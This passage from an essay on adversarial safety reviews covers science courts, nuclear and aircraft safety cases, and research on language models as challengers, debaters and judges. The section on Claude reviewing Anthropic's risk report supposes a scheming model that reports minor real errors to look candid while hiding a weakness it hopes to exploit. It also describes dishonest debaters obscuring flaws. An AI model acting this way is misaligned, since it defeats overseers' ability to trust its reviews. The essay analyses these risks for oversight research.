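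The hearing brought out a doubt that the agency's own reviewers had dismissed, but it does not show that the doubt was correct. The board and the commissioner could both have been reasonable, since they were judging how much uncertainty the law allows. The long dispute also produced better evidence, because Searle did much of the clinical research it relied on at the hearing only after Olney and Turner had objected.

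Hayes had to publish his reasons for overruling the board, so anyone can compare the two decisions point by point, whereas there is no such record when an agency overrules an internal reviewer in a meeting.

### Four objections to the science court

Critics of the 1976 plan mostly doubted that anyone could separate facts from values. Casper argued that even deciding which factual questions matter requires political judgement. Mazur calls this objection a red herring, because participants in every trial wrote factual questions without mentioning policy. He says that only blatant policy preferences need to be excluded, and that values everyone shares do no harm.

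Mazur is right that people can word a question neutrally, but Casper was asking who chooses the questions. In Minnesota the farmers rejected a court whose only question was about health. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who favours science courts of a different kind, argues similarly in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that nobody can debate the science properly without knowing what it is for. She also considers Kantrowitz's version elitist. In a safety review, the developer should therefore not decide alone which claims go to the judges. The patients who will wear the pump may care about a hazard that neither the engineers nor the challenger has listed.

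Other critics thought an adversary hearing would reward winning rather than finding the truth. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, called the procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth because it puts fairness first. Mazur had expected some polarisation and thought it could help, since extreme positions are easier to tell apart. The fusion review and the power-line exchange suggest that scientists can argue without becoming more extreme, but no one in either faced cross-examination by a hostile lawyer in front of the press.

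A third group feared that the judges would become too powerful. Dorothy Nelkin, who studied scientific controversies, warned that readers would take the findings as definitive and forget the qualifications. Others compared the court to the Church's treatment of Galileo. Kantrowitz answered that the judges would publish their reasoning and take great care not to recommend policy. The aspartame board had more power than Kantrowitz wanted judges to have, because it could withdraw approval. Even so, a commissioner reversed its decision in less than ten months. For a safety regulator, the greater danger may be that a board has too little authority.

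The last objection is that a hearing with two sides makes a fringe view look as respectable as the mainstream one. One of the experts who refused to debate Marino gave this reason, saying that a science court might lend Marino's arguments undeserved credence. Kantrowitz relied on the judges to correct that impression, but people who watch the debate may never read the judges' findings.

### The climate red team

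The objection about equal standing became prominent again in 2017, when the physicist Steven Koonin proposed that a "red team" attack an official assessment of climate science and a "blue team" defend it. Scott Pruitt, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, took up the idea, but the White House stopped it before any debate took place. Many climate scientists had objected that thousands of researchers had already criticised one another's work through peer review, and that two teams of equal size would make those researchers seem more divided than they were.

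In 2025 the US Energy Department set up only one of the teams. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five researchers known for criticising mainstream climate science, including Koonin, to form a Climate Working Group. In a report published in July, they argued that warming from carbon dioxide does less economic damage than people commonly believe. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report the same day in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. More than 85 scientists replied with a rebuttal of over 400 pages.

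Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August, relying on a law that requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and meet in public. The department dissolved the group in September, and in January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the law.

The working group is a poor test of a science court, because it had no opposing side and no judges. Its organisers chose members for their views, as did the organisers of the Team B panel on Soviet objectives. Kantrowitz's procedure would at least have required the group's five members to list their factual claims, let others challenge each one, and wait for neutral scientists to rule before an agency used the results.

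But neutral judges would not entirely remove the problem of giving both sides equal standing. It is most serious when the answer depends on the weight of thousands of studies, because a few hours of debate cannot convey how many support each side. It is less serious for the claim that a pump never exceeds maxDose, because a single confirmed excessive dose would refute it.

### Copper canisters before a Swedish court

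A Swedish court has heard arguments about the safety of a repository for spent nuclear fuel. In 2011 the nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, applied to build it at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. In its KBS-3 design, workers seal the fuel in copper canisters with walls five centimetres thick, surround them with clay and bury them about 500 metres down in granite. The repository must protect people and the environment for about 100,000 years, so nobody can test it for more than a small fraction of that time.

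The argument depends heavily on the copper. SKB holds that copper hardly corrodes at that depth, because the groundwater contains no oxygen once the repository has been closed for a while. Researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reported experiments in which copper corroded in pure water without oxygen. SKB and other scientists disputed the results. If the researchers were right, the absence of oxygen would not be enough to protect the canisters, and a basic inference in the safety case would fail.

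Swedish law required two bodies to review the application. The Radiation Safety Authority, which regulates nuclear sites, examined it under the nuclear law. The Land and Environment Court examined it under the environmental code and held a five-week public hearing in autumn 2017, where environmental groups and the corrosion researchers could argue against SKB. The court's panel included technically trained judges as well as lawyers.

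The two reviewers gave the government their opinions on the same day, January 23, 2018. The regulator recommended approval. The court advised against it unless SKB provided more evidence that the canisters would last. The judges named several specific doubts:

- corrosion in water without oxygen
- pitting and cracking caused by sulphide in the groundwater
- hydrogen making the copper brittle
- the effect of radiation on these processes

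The court found only that SKB had not yet shown that the canisters wouldn't leak. The regulator knew about the same doubts but considered them small enough to resolve at later stages of licensing, when SKB would need its permission again. The court and the regulator therefore disagreed partly about when a proposer has to answer a doubt. The regulator's approach is practical for a project that will take decades, but discovering that the canister is unsuitable becomes more expensive with each stage.

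SKB submitted more evidence on the copper in April 2019, and the regulator still supported the application. The government approved the repository in January 2022. The court issued the environmental permit, with conditions, in October 2024, and construction began in January 2025.

As with aspartame, an independent panel found that the proposer had not ruled out a danger, and the government later decided that the proposer had. The Swedish procedure handled the doubts better in one respect, because the court told SKB exactly what was missing and SKB had to address it before the government decided. It is hard to say whether the court found anything the regulator had missed, because the regulator had been studying copper corrosion for years. But the court clearly contributed by refusing to postpone the question.

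### Getting a doubt admitted

In the United States, opponents of a nuclear licence can challenge the application before an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which usually has one lawyer and two technical experts. Opponents must first submit specific objections, called contentions. Each contention must identify the disputed part of the application, give supporting facts or expert opinion, and show a genuine dispute about something that could affect the licence. The board rejects contentions that don't meet these requirements, so many objections never reach a hearing.

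This resembles the requirement that a useful defeater name the step it attacks. It also deals with the problem in Mazur's exchange, since the applicant has the burden of proof on a contention once the board admits it, and opponents don't have to prove that the plant will hurt anyone.

The difficulty for opponents comes earlier, because they have to supply facts and expert support before they can see most of the applicant's internal documents. If a similar board heard the case for the insulin pump, it would probably admit the objection that 400 tests are too few, because anyone can check the arithmetic. It would probably reject a suspicion that something goes wrong at midnight, unless a nurse or an engineer had already seen it happen.

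## Language models as challengers and judges

Opponents of a nuclear licence need experts to support their contentions, but a language model can draft a hundred objections to the insulin pump's safety case in a few minutes. Researchers have tried having models write defeaters for a safety case, argue against the view that a human group is settling on, and debate another model in front of a judge. All three methods produce objections with little effort, but somebody still has to work out which ones are right.

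### Drafting defeaters

To get defeaters from a model, researchers first turn the argument diagram into text that labels every claim, inference and piece of evidence. They then write a prompt that explains the notation, includes the text and asks for doubts, each attached to a label. People then score the doubts the model raises.

Early work mostly tested whether a model knew the notation. In 2024, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, such as which types of defeater exist. Two researchers graded its answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The paper left the search for defeaters in real safety cases to later work.

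By November 2025 four members of that team had moved on to complete arguments. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review four published assurance cases drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. Each prompt named one thing to check, and the most detailed prompts added step-by-step instructions and an example of a human review. With five repeats of every combination, this produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers scored them all by hand, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got these average scores with the most detailed prompts:

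| What the model checked | How well it explained its points | How free it was of invented claims | How useful the review was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the evidence connect to the top claim? | 1.3 | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Does the diagram break the notation's rules? | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Is the argument complete and unambiguous? | 1.25 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Can a critic defeat the argument? | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3 |

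The last row matters most for a challenger. The model explained its objections almost perfectly, but its reviews were only moderately useful, so a busy engineer may mistake a well-explained objection for a good one.

One of the four cases was for a pump that gives patients pain relief. It included a claim that the designers had dealt with overinfusion (delivering too much of the drug), but no supporting argument or evidence. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this gap and suggested adding test results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged it too, but wrongly reported that a claim about underinfusion, which had the same label in the diagram, also lacked evidence.

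A model can spot an unsupported claim without knowing anything about pumps. The models had more trouble criticising the substance of a case. For a self-driving system, DeepSeek-R1 objected that the operational testing logs might not support the claims that relied on them if the logs covered too few scenarios. This is true of any logs, and the objection doesn't name a missing scenario. The models also complained about documents that the cases cited but the researchers had not supplied, much as an outside critic may assume that work kept private was never done.

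All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably do better, but Yu and colleagues' scores can't show by how much.

### What a long list costs

Whether a model's doubts are useful depends on yield, the number of good doubts it produces, and precision, the share of all its doubts that are good. A model can increase its yield just by writing more doubts, while its precision falls and reviewers waste time on bad ones.

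In the test by Viger, Murphy and colleagues, developers confirmed 25% of 171 drafted defeaters, or about 43. If checking each draft takes 20 minutes, checking all of them takes 57 hours, or about 80 minutes per confirmed defeater. The checking would be worthwhile if one of the 43 revealed a fatal flaw that everyone else had missed. If a human reviewer would have found 40 of them anyway, the 57 hours would add only three.

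Yu and colleagues could not calculate precision, because there is no public set of correct reviews to compare with. They also could not calculate recall, the share of known flaws that a model finds. Researchers could build a test from a safety case whose defeaters people have already listed, such as the one for the Large Hadron Collider. They would remove its 105 defeaters, ask a model for doubts about the case, count how many match the removed defeaters, and have the CERN experts judge the rest.

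That test would mostly reward a model for repeating what people had already thought of, and the model might have seen the published answers during training. An unpublished case with a planted flaw, as suggested earlier for human panels, would avoid both problems.

### Arguing with a group of people

A model playing devil's advocate in group sessions might avoid some of the problems a human has in that role, since it has no career to protect and colleagues can't punish it for objecting. The 2025 experiment by Lee, Kim and colleagues did not measure whether such a model improves decisions.

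In a larger experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) put 414 people into 138 online groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each member knew some facts that the others lacked, as in the pilot experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. A third of the groups worked without a model, a third had a model that wrote to the whole group, and the rest had a model that wrote to each member privately.

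After each new message, the model scored three possible responses for helpfulness: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate when the group agreed too quickly. It sent the highest-scoring response if it scored above 70 out of 100. The model was not given the facts about the candidates or told which one was best.

All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a model (33%) and in 26 of the 46 with either type of model (57%). The true gain could plausibly be from about 7 to 41 percentage points.

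This is good evidence that a model can help a group decide, but weaker evidence that devil's advocacy helps. Nearly everyone received a summary and most people also saw a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A group counted as correct only if its members were unanimous, and groups with a model were much more likely to reach unanimity. Some of the gain may have come from persuading a last holdout who was wrong, and in a safety review the same pressure could silence someone with a valid objection.

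Most groups also probably started with some disagreement, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. A manufacturer's panel may lack that advantage. Córdova and colleagues note that the task would be harder if everyone initially preferred the same wrong candidate, which is closer to the situation of a panel that already wants to approve the pump.

### Did people listen to the machine?

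People with power over a decision can easily ignore a model. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions pushed seniors towards a cautious option and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Every group did one task without AI and another with a model that posted a counterargument every eight turns. In half the groups, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

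Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and the models had little effect on those decisions. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the seniors were wrong to ignore the models.

The counterarguments did make juniors more satisfied with the outcome, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Juniors felt less safe with the private channel, by about 1.4 points, although it was meant to protect them. Some had expected their view to have more influence if the model expressed it, and then watched the seniors dismiss it. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

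The tester who knows that nobody ran the pump after six in the evening could tell a model in confidence, and the model could ask the panel about night-time use. But the engineers may treat the question as one more automatic objection, so the tester would do better to write to an outside specialist who can delay sales, as suggested earlier.

When one person is developing a proposal, much of the benefit of being challenged may not require a model. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice Interaction Designers*, Han and Martelaro (2026) had 45 design students redesign a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. Some students then faced objections that a model wrote on behalf of residents and city staff, others read guidance based on the model's instructions, and the rest reviewed their work without help.

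Both the model and the written guidance led students to reconsider more and make more improvements than unaided review did. The model raised more conflicting viewpoints, and students who used it produced and discarded more ideas than those with the guidance. A safety team could therefore start with a page of good critical questions and then see what a model adds. But counting changes does not show that the final designs were better.

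### Two debaters or one consultant

In AI safety research, debate usually means that two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy resembles a safety review with a proposer and no challenger.

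The first convincing result came from human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered hard questions about a passage they had not read, seeing only the experts' arguments and short quotations from the passage. They were correct 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer.

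Michael and colleagues found signs that more skilled debaters made the judges more accurate, while more skilled consultants made them less accurate. They traced 52% of the errors in consultancy to experts who obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do better. These findings are a strong argument for giving a capable model an opponent.

Khan and colleagues (2024) then used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

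Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had read something the judge had not, but on the other tasks this comparison gave mixed results.

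Debate seems to suit a safety review, where the manufacturer knows much more than the regulator, but the challenger needs access to the manufacturer's evidence. In the reading experiments, both debaters had the passage. If the pump's manufacturer withholds its test logs from the challenger, the challenger can't quote the entry that proves the manufacturer wrong, and the debate becomes more like a consultancy.

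Consultancy is also a weak baseline. The consultant must argue for its assigned answer even when that answer is wrong, whereas a cooperative reviewer who had read the passage could tell the judge the answer. These experiments therefore show the value of giving an advocate an opponent, but they do not compare adversarial review with help from an honest reviewer.

More recent work suggests that a judge's existing opinions affect how much debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Their judgements were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but sceptics of mainstream views gained much less than others. An official who has already decided that the pump is safe may likewise learn less from a debate than an undecided colleague.

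Long arguments create a different problem, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A dishonest debater can use little computation to build an argument whose flaw an honest opponent would need an infeasible amount of computation to find. A challenger may be sure that a 500-node safety case is wrong but unable to say which node is at fault. The paper proves that under a new set of rules, an honest debater can win with roughly as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in estimating how likely each step is do not change the conclusion. Many safety arguments may not be stable, since a single wrong assumption about the maximum dose can overturn the whole case.

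### Can a model be the judge?

A company that receives a thousand model-written objections will be tempted to have another model sort them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the closest available test of that kind of judgement, though it uses AI safety research proposals instead of safety cases. It tested whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with them most often, at 60%.

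Even the 60% may be partly luck. If 19 models had flipped a coin for every pair, the best would have scored about that well roughly half the time. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and there was a similar rise on a harder version of the test, which suggests some real ability.

The other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce. With only 92 pairs, that range is wide, so even the lowest score, about 41%, does not necessarily mean that the model has bad taste.

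The human benchmark has limits too. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. A reader in the online discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. The objection is fair, and both might do better with more time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worthwhile, so it is also unknown how often the experts were right.

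Some of the models' mistakes would matter in a hearing between a proposer and a challenger. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, so anyone using a model as judge should run each case in both orders and distrust a verdict that changes. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

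Another test suggests that models are too generous. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a major conference and used the reviewers' soundness scores as the standard. According to a summary of the paper, current models show a persistent optimism bias. In a judge of safety cases, optimism is a worse error than pessimism because it leads the judge to approve bad cases.

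Asking several models does not obviously help. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the four models gave the assurance cases similar average marks, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale where 1 means no flaws, but they agreed on individual ratings about as often as they would have by chance. A regulator who saw only the averages would think the models agreed.

### Teams of models

Models that work together can also agree too easily. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, studied teams of models that answer difficult medical questions. In two existing systems, the models settled on an answer without real discussion for 61% to 89% of questions. Wang and colleagues added a model whose job was to disagree, and told it to object more forcefully when the others agreed quickly. In the new system, the share fell to 17% on one set of questions and 11% on another.

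Accuracy averaged about 45% on nine sets of hard questions, compared with 32.5% for the best earlier model. We can't attribute all of the gain to the dissenter, because the new system also used a different underlying model and a team instead of a single model.

A dissenter of this kind only has to object. A developer that uses a team of models to review a safety case should probably also assign one of them to make sure every serious doubt gets an answer.

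### Claude on the risks of Claude

When Claude reviewed the draft of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it was assessing an argument about whether models like itself are safe.

Claude's approval of the report can't help establish that Claude is trustworthy. Suppose a well-behaved model would endorse the report 80% of the time. A model hiding dangerous goals would benefit from being trusted, so it would endorse the report at least as often. The endorsement is then no more likely from a safe model than from a dangerous one, so it should not make anyone more confident that Claude is safe.

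Claude's objections can still be valuable, because people can check many of them without trusting Claude. If a model had pointed out the miscount in Anthropic's earlier survey of employees, anyone with the answers could have confirmed it in a minute. The danger is that a scheming model could report a dozen real but minor errors, gain a reputation for candour, and leave out the one weakness it hoped to exploit.

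A model can miss a flaw without having bad motives. Models from the same company have similar training and may share blind spots. Anthropic could ask another developer's model for a second review and plant errors in a draft to measure how many Claude finds. Neither check would catch a model that reports ordinary errors and conceals only those that concern its own goals.

Anthropic also used a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search for evidence. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the biological-weapons filter and the logging of flagged messages for contractors' chats. The Next Web reported that 133 million chats were affected. Claude Sonnet 5 examined every message that people had sent during the affected period and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

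This is a sensible job for a model, because people can read 1,197 transcripts but not 133 million. Dangerous chats that the model failed to mark are much harder to find. If staff read 1,000 random unmarked chats and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of unmarked chats were dangerous. Across 133 million chats, the model could still have missed up to about 400,000.

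People outside the company could also have examined the report before Anthropic relied on it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, had the power to request an external review and had not used it. METR did review two parts of the report that autumn, and its reviewers, unlike Claude, were not judging an argument about themselves.

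## When challenge raises confidence without testing the claim

A panel questions an insulin pump's safety case and finds nothing seriously wrong. How much more confident in the pump the regulator should be depends on the panel's detection rate, the probability that it finds a fatal flaw in the argument if there is one. When that rate is close to zero, the session is a ritual challenge. The panel meets, raises objections and signs the minutes, but a bad safety case would have passed almost as easily as a good one.

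Suppose a regulator receives 100 safety cases and knows from experience that about 80 will be sound and 20 will have a fatal flaw. A panel with a detection rate of 5% catches one of the 20. The other 99 pass, and 80 of them are sound, so a case that has passed has an 81% chance of being sound. A panel with a detection rate of 70% catches 14. Of the 86 that pass, 80 are sound, so the chance rises to 93%.

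In general, if the argument is sound with prior probability p, the detection rate is d, and the panel raises no false alarms, the probability that the argument is sound after a clean session is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p = 0.8, this gives:

| Detection rate | Chance that the argument is sound after a clean session | Chance that a fatal flaw remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 5% | 81% | 19% |
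| 30% | 85% | 15% |
| 70% | 93% | 7% |
| 95% | 99% | 1% |

A ritual challenge session wastes time but doesn't mislead anyone who knows its detection rate. It does harm when people think it had a 70% chance of catching a fatal flaw, if there was one, and the real chance was 5%. When the session finds nothing, they believe there is a 7% chance that a fatal flaw remains, but the true figure is 19%. Outsiders can easily make this mistake because they usually learn only who sat on the panel, how long it met and that it found nothing.

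A flaw counts as detected only if the meeting also accepts the critic's objection. If managers persuade everyone to dismiss it, the minutes will still show that no flaw was found. If a critic spots 70% of fatal flaws but the company accepts only one in 14 of those objections, the session's detection rate is 5%.

A panel's past record can help show how well it detects fatal flaws. Over ten cases of this kind, the 70% panel has a 78% chance of finding at least one fatal flaw, and the 5% panel has a 10% chance. Ten clean sessions are therefore about four times as likely with the weak panel as with the strong one. A company may present such a record as proof of good engineering, and it might be right, but a regulator should first ask whether the panel has ever stopped a case from going ahead.

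### Assurance that nobody has earned

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call the wider problem "probative blindness", which occurs when a safety activity provides unwarranted assurance. They find it in accidents, with hindsight, and in everyday safety work. A test can produce it as easily as a meeting. The pump's 400 clean tests produce it if the manufacturer takes them as proof that the pump will never exceed maxDose.

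Ritual challenge is a particularly persuasive form of probative blindness because it looks like a way to prevent it. A regulator who distrusts a manufacturer's optimism may relax on hearing that independent experts have attacked the manufacturer's safety argument.

The experts' presence may be worth less than it seems. In a second paper, *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander examined human estimates of how likely an accident is. People have more confidence in an analysis when it uses experts, when it draws on several of them, and when it combines their answers by a formal method. But Rae and Alexander conclude that experts' estimates of risk are no more accurate than other people's, and that combining them formally does not make them more valid.

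This finding suggests that a company can make a panel look more rigorous, by adding professors and a scoring procedure, without making the panel more likely to be right. The finding is about estimating probabilities, so it doesn't show that experts are bad at finding flaws in an argument. In the team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case, the experienced members spotted more problems than the others.

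### How the Nimrod safety case passed

The best-documented example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most probable cause was fuel touching a hot air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, examined how the aircraft's safety case had won approval a year or two earlier.

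The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis. A project team at the Ministry of Defence was the customer and completed the last phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, so of the three it came closest to being a challenger.

BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These included the duct fire hazard, H73. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards were still open.

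QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, where its staff asked no intelligent questions. The company later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and it had also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Anyone in the room, even without understanding fuel systems, could have exposed the problem by asking how many hazards were still open, and an honest answer would have stopped the meeting.

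The ministry and its adviser both relied on BAE Systems' account of its own work, so their signatures added almost nothing to the company's own. If each of the three organisations had independently had a 50% chance of noticing the open hazards, there would have been an 87.5% chance that at least one noticed. Someone who later saw all three signatures could reasonably, but wrongly, have felt reassured.

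The ministry's team still had to deal with the open hazards. It closed one of them, H73, by classifying it as "Tolerable", without any change to the aircraft. Part of the reasoning, as Yuan and Kelly reconstruct it, was that service records showed fuel leaks at a rate between one in a million and one in ten million, which counts as "Improbable" under the standards.

Yuan and Kelly list questions that a critic could have asked about this step: whether the database recorded minor leaks, whether the people who maintained the aircraft agreed with it, and whether anyone had modified the aircraft since the early data were collected. The maintainers disagreed and thought that leaks from fuel couplings were far more frequent. Engineers had since added equipment for refuelling in flight, and Haddon-Cave's inquiry concluded that an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source of the fuel.

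Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking such questions might have prevented the accident. That is plausible, but they chose the questions knowing which hazard had destroyed the aircraft. A reviewer in 2004 would have had to ask them about every hazard on the list. Operators and engineers from the Nimrod's home base could have answered them, but Haddon-Cave notes that none had any part in drawing up the safety case.

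BAE Systems first responded to the review by saying that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. QinetiQ said it would try to learn from the review. Uncertainty about the exact source of the fuel does not excuse the sign-off, because an adviser who has not read a report cannot vouch for it, whether or not the aircraft later crashes.

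Investigators examined these meetings so closely only because an aircraft was lost. Other safety cases may have passed the same way without an accident, but nobody has counted them.

### Why everyone expected it to pass

The people who worked on the Nimrod safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. If everyone at a meeting has already decided that a system is safe, the discussion can only delay approval. The same is true when managers have already promised a launch date or sold the product.

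*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes a ministry that had a huge number of safety committees but a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions, so more committees would not have helped. Haddon-Cave warned that consensus can give false comfort, and said he preferred to have "Mr Awkward at the back of the room".

Someone who raises difficult objections helps only if the others might change their minds. One way to check is to ask managers before the session which finding would lead them to postpone the decision, and how long a delay they could accept. If they can't name such a finding, the panel's detection rate is effectively zero, however good its members are.

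### Domesticated dissenters

A group can also keep its critic but stop listening to them. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House until 1966, watched this happen as the United States went deeper into the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he called it the domestication of dissenters.

The main example is George Ball, the under secretary of state. After he voiced doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak each time they considered escalating. Thomson supposes that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given the case against escalation a full hearing. They then escalated the war. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

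Ball was sincere, so he should have had an advantage over critics who only play a part. But giving him the role of devil's advocate let his colleagues treat his view as a performance, much as Nemeth's second experiment would suggest.

The dissenters also had reasons to cooperate. Thomson describes an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials stay silent on one issue to keep their influence for the next. A safety engineer who has delayed two products may let the third one pass for the same reason. Each decision to keep quiet can be reasonable, but an engineer who makes that choice every time never uses the influence they are saving.

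Some doubters ended up defending the war to the public because their superiors thought they would be good at calming other doubters. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his time doing this. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

The psychologist Irving Janis used Thomson's account in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of how close-knit groups of policymakers avoid disagreement. Janis thought such groups tolerate dissenters who keep within limits and leave the group's basic assumptions alone. He still recommended appointing devil's advocates, and thought Robert Kennedy had played the role well during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The role fails when everyone can predict what the critic will say and knows that it won't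 affect the decision.

Thomson's account is one insider's memory, and he opposed the policy. He also admits that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent, so a domesticated critic may still do some good. But an outsider who heard that the president's advisers regularly listened to a devil's advocate would have overestimated how severely they had tested their plans.

The insulin pump's manufacturer could record what happens to each critic's objections. If a doctor has objected to maxDose at five meetings and the engineers have never changed anything or written a reply, inviting the doctor to a sixth will not make the pump safer. If the objection is right, replacing the doctor with a less predictable critic would leave the problem unfixed.

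### What a hearing leaves out

A thorough challenge can still miss a fatal flaw if its terms of reference exclude the doubtful premise. If the panel reviewing the pump's safety case is allowed to question the tests but not maxDose, it can't discover that maxDose is too high for a small child.

Suppose the panel finds 70% of the fatal flaws within its scope, but a third of all fatal flaws lie outside it. The panel then finds about 47% of all fatal flaws, and a case that passes has an 88% chance of being sound instead of 93%. An honest report would state what the panel was not allowed to question, so that readers could make this correction.

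Audits are often too narrow. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what happened in practice. Haddon-Cave quotes the inspector's further complaint that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Auditors could truthfully report that the operator was following its safety case, and a reader could easily conclude that the railway was safe.

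The Windscale Inquiry of 1977 had a much wider scope. British Nuclear Fuels wanted to build a plant at Windscale, the site of the 1957 reactor fire, to reprocess used fuel from British and foreign reactors. A judge, Roger Parker, heard evidence for 100 days, and objectors could cross-examine the company's witnesses. He recommended approving the plant, and Parliament did so in 1978.

In *Rationality and Ritual* (1982), the sociologist Brian Wynne argued that the inquiry, though not a sham, had worked as a ritual that presented a political choice as a set of facts a fair-minded judge could discover. Many objectors saw the plant as a step towards a society dependent on plutonium, and doubted that the nuclear industry and its regulators deserved trust. Parker treated the plant as a single decision to settle on the evidence. Doubts about whether institutions would behave well in 30 years' time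 were hard to prove in that setting, so they counted for little, and the objectors who held them appeared to have lost an argument about facts.

Wynne had taken part on the objectors' side, so he was not a neutral observer. The inquiry also asked whether Britain should reprocess this kind of fuel at all, which is more than most safety reviews do. A hundred days of cross-examination may have had a good chance of exposing technical errors but almost no chance of exposing mistaken trust, and the judge's conclusion covered both.

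Safety cases rest on similar assumptions about organisations. The pump's manufacturer assumes that somebody will investigate complaints and recall faulty pumps. Testing the pump cannot show that this will happen, and a panel of engineers might not see it as their job to ask.

### Closing a doubt by rewording it

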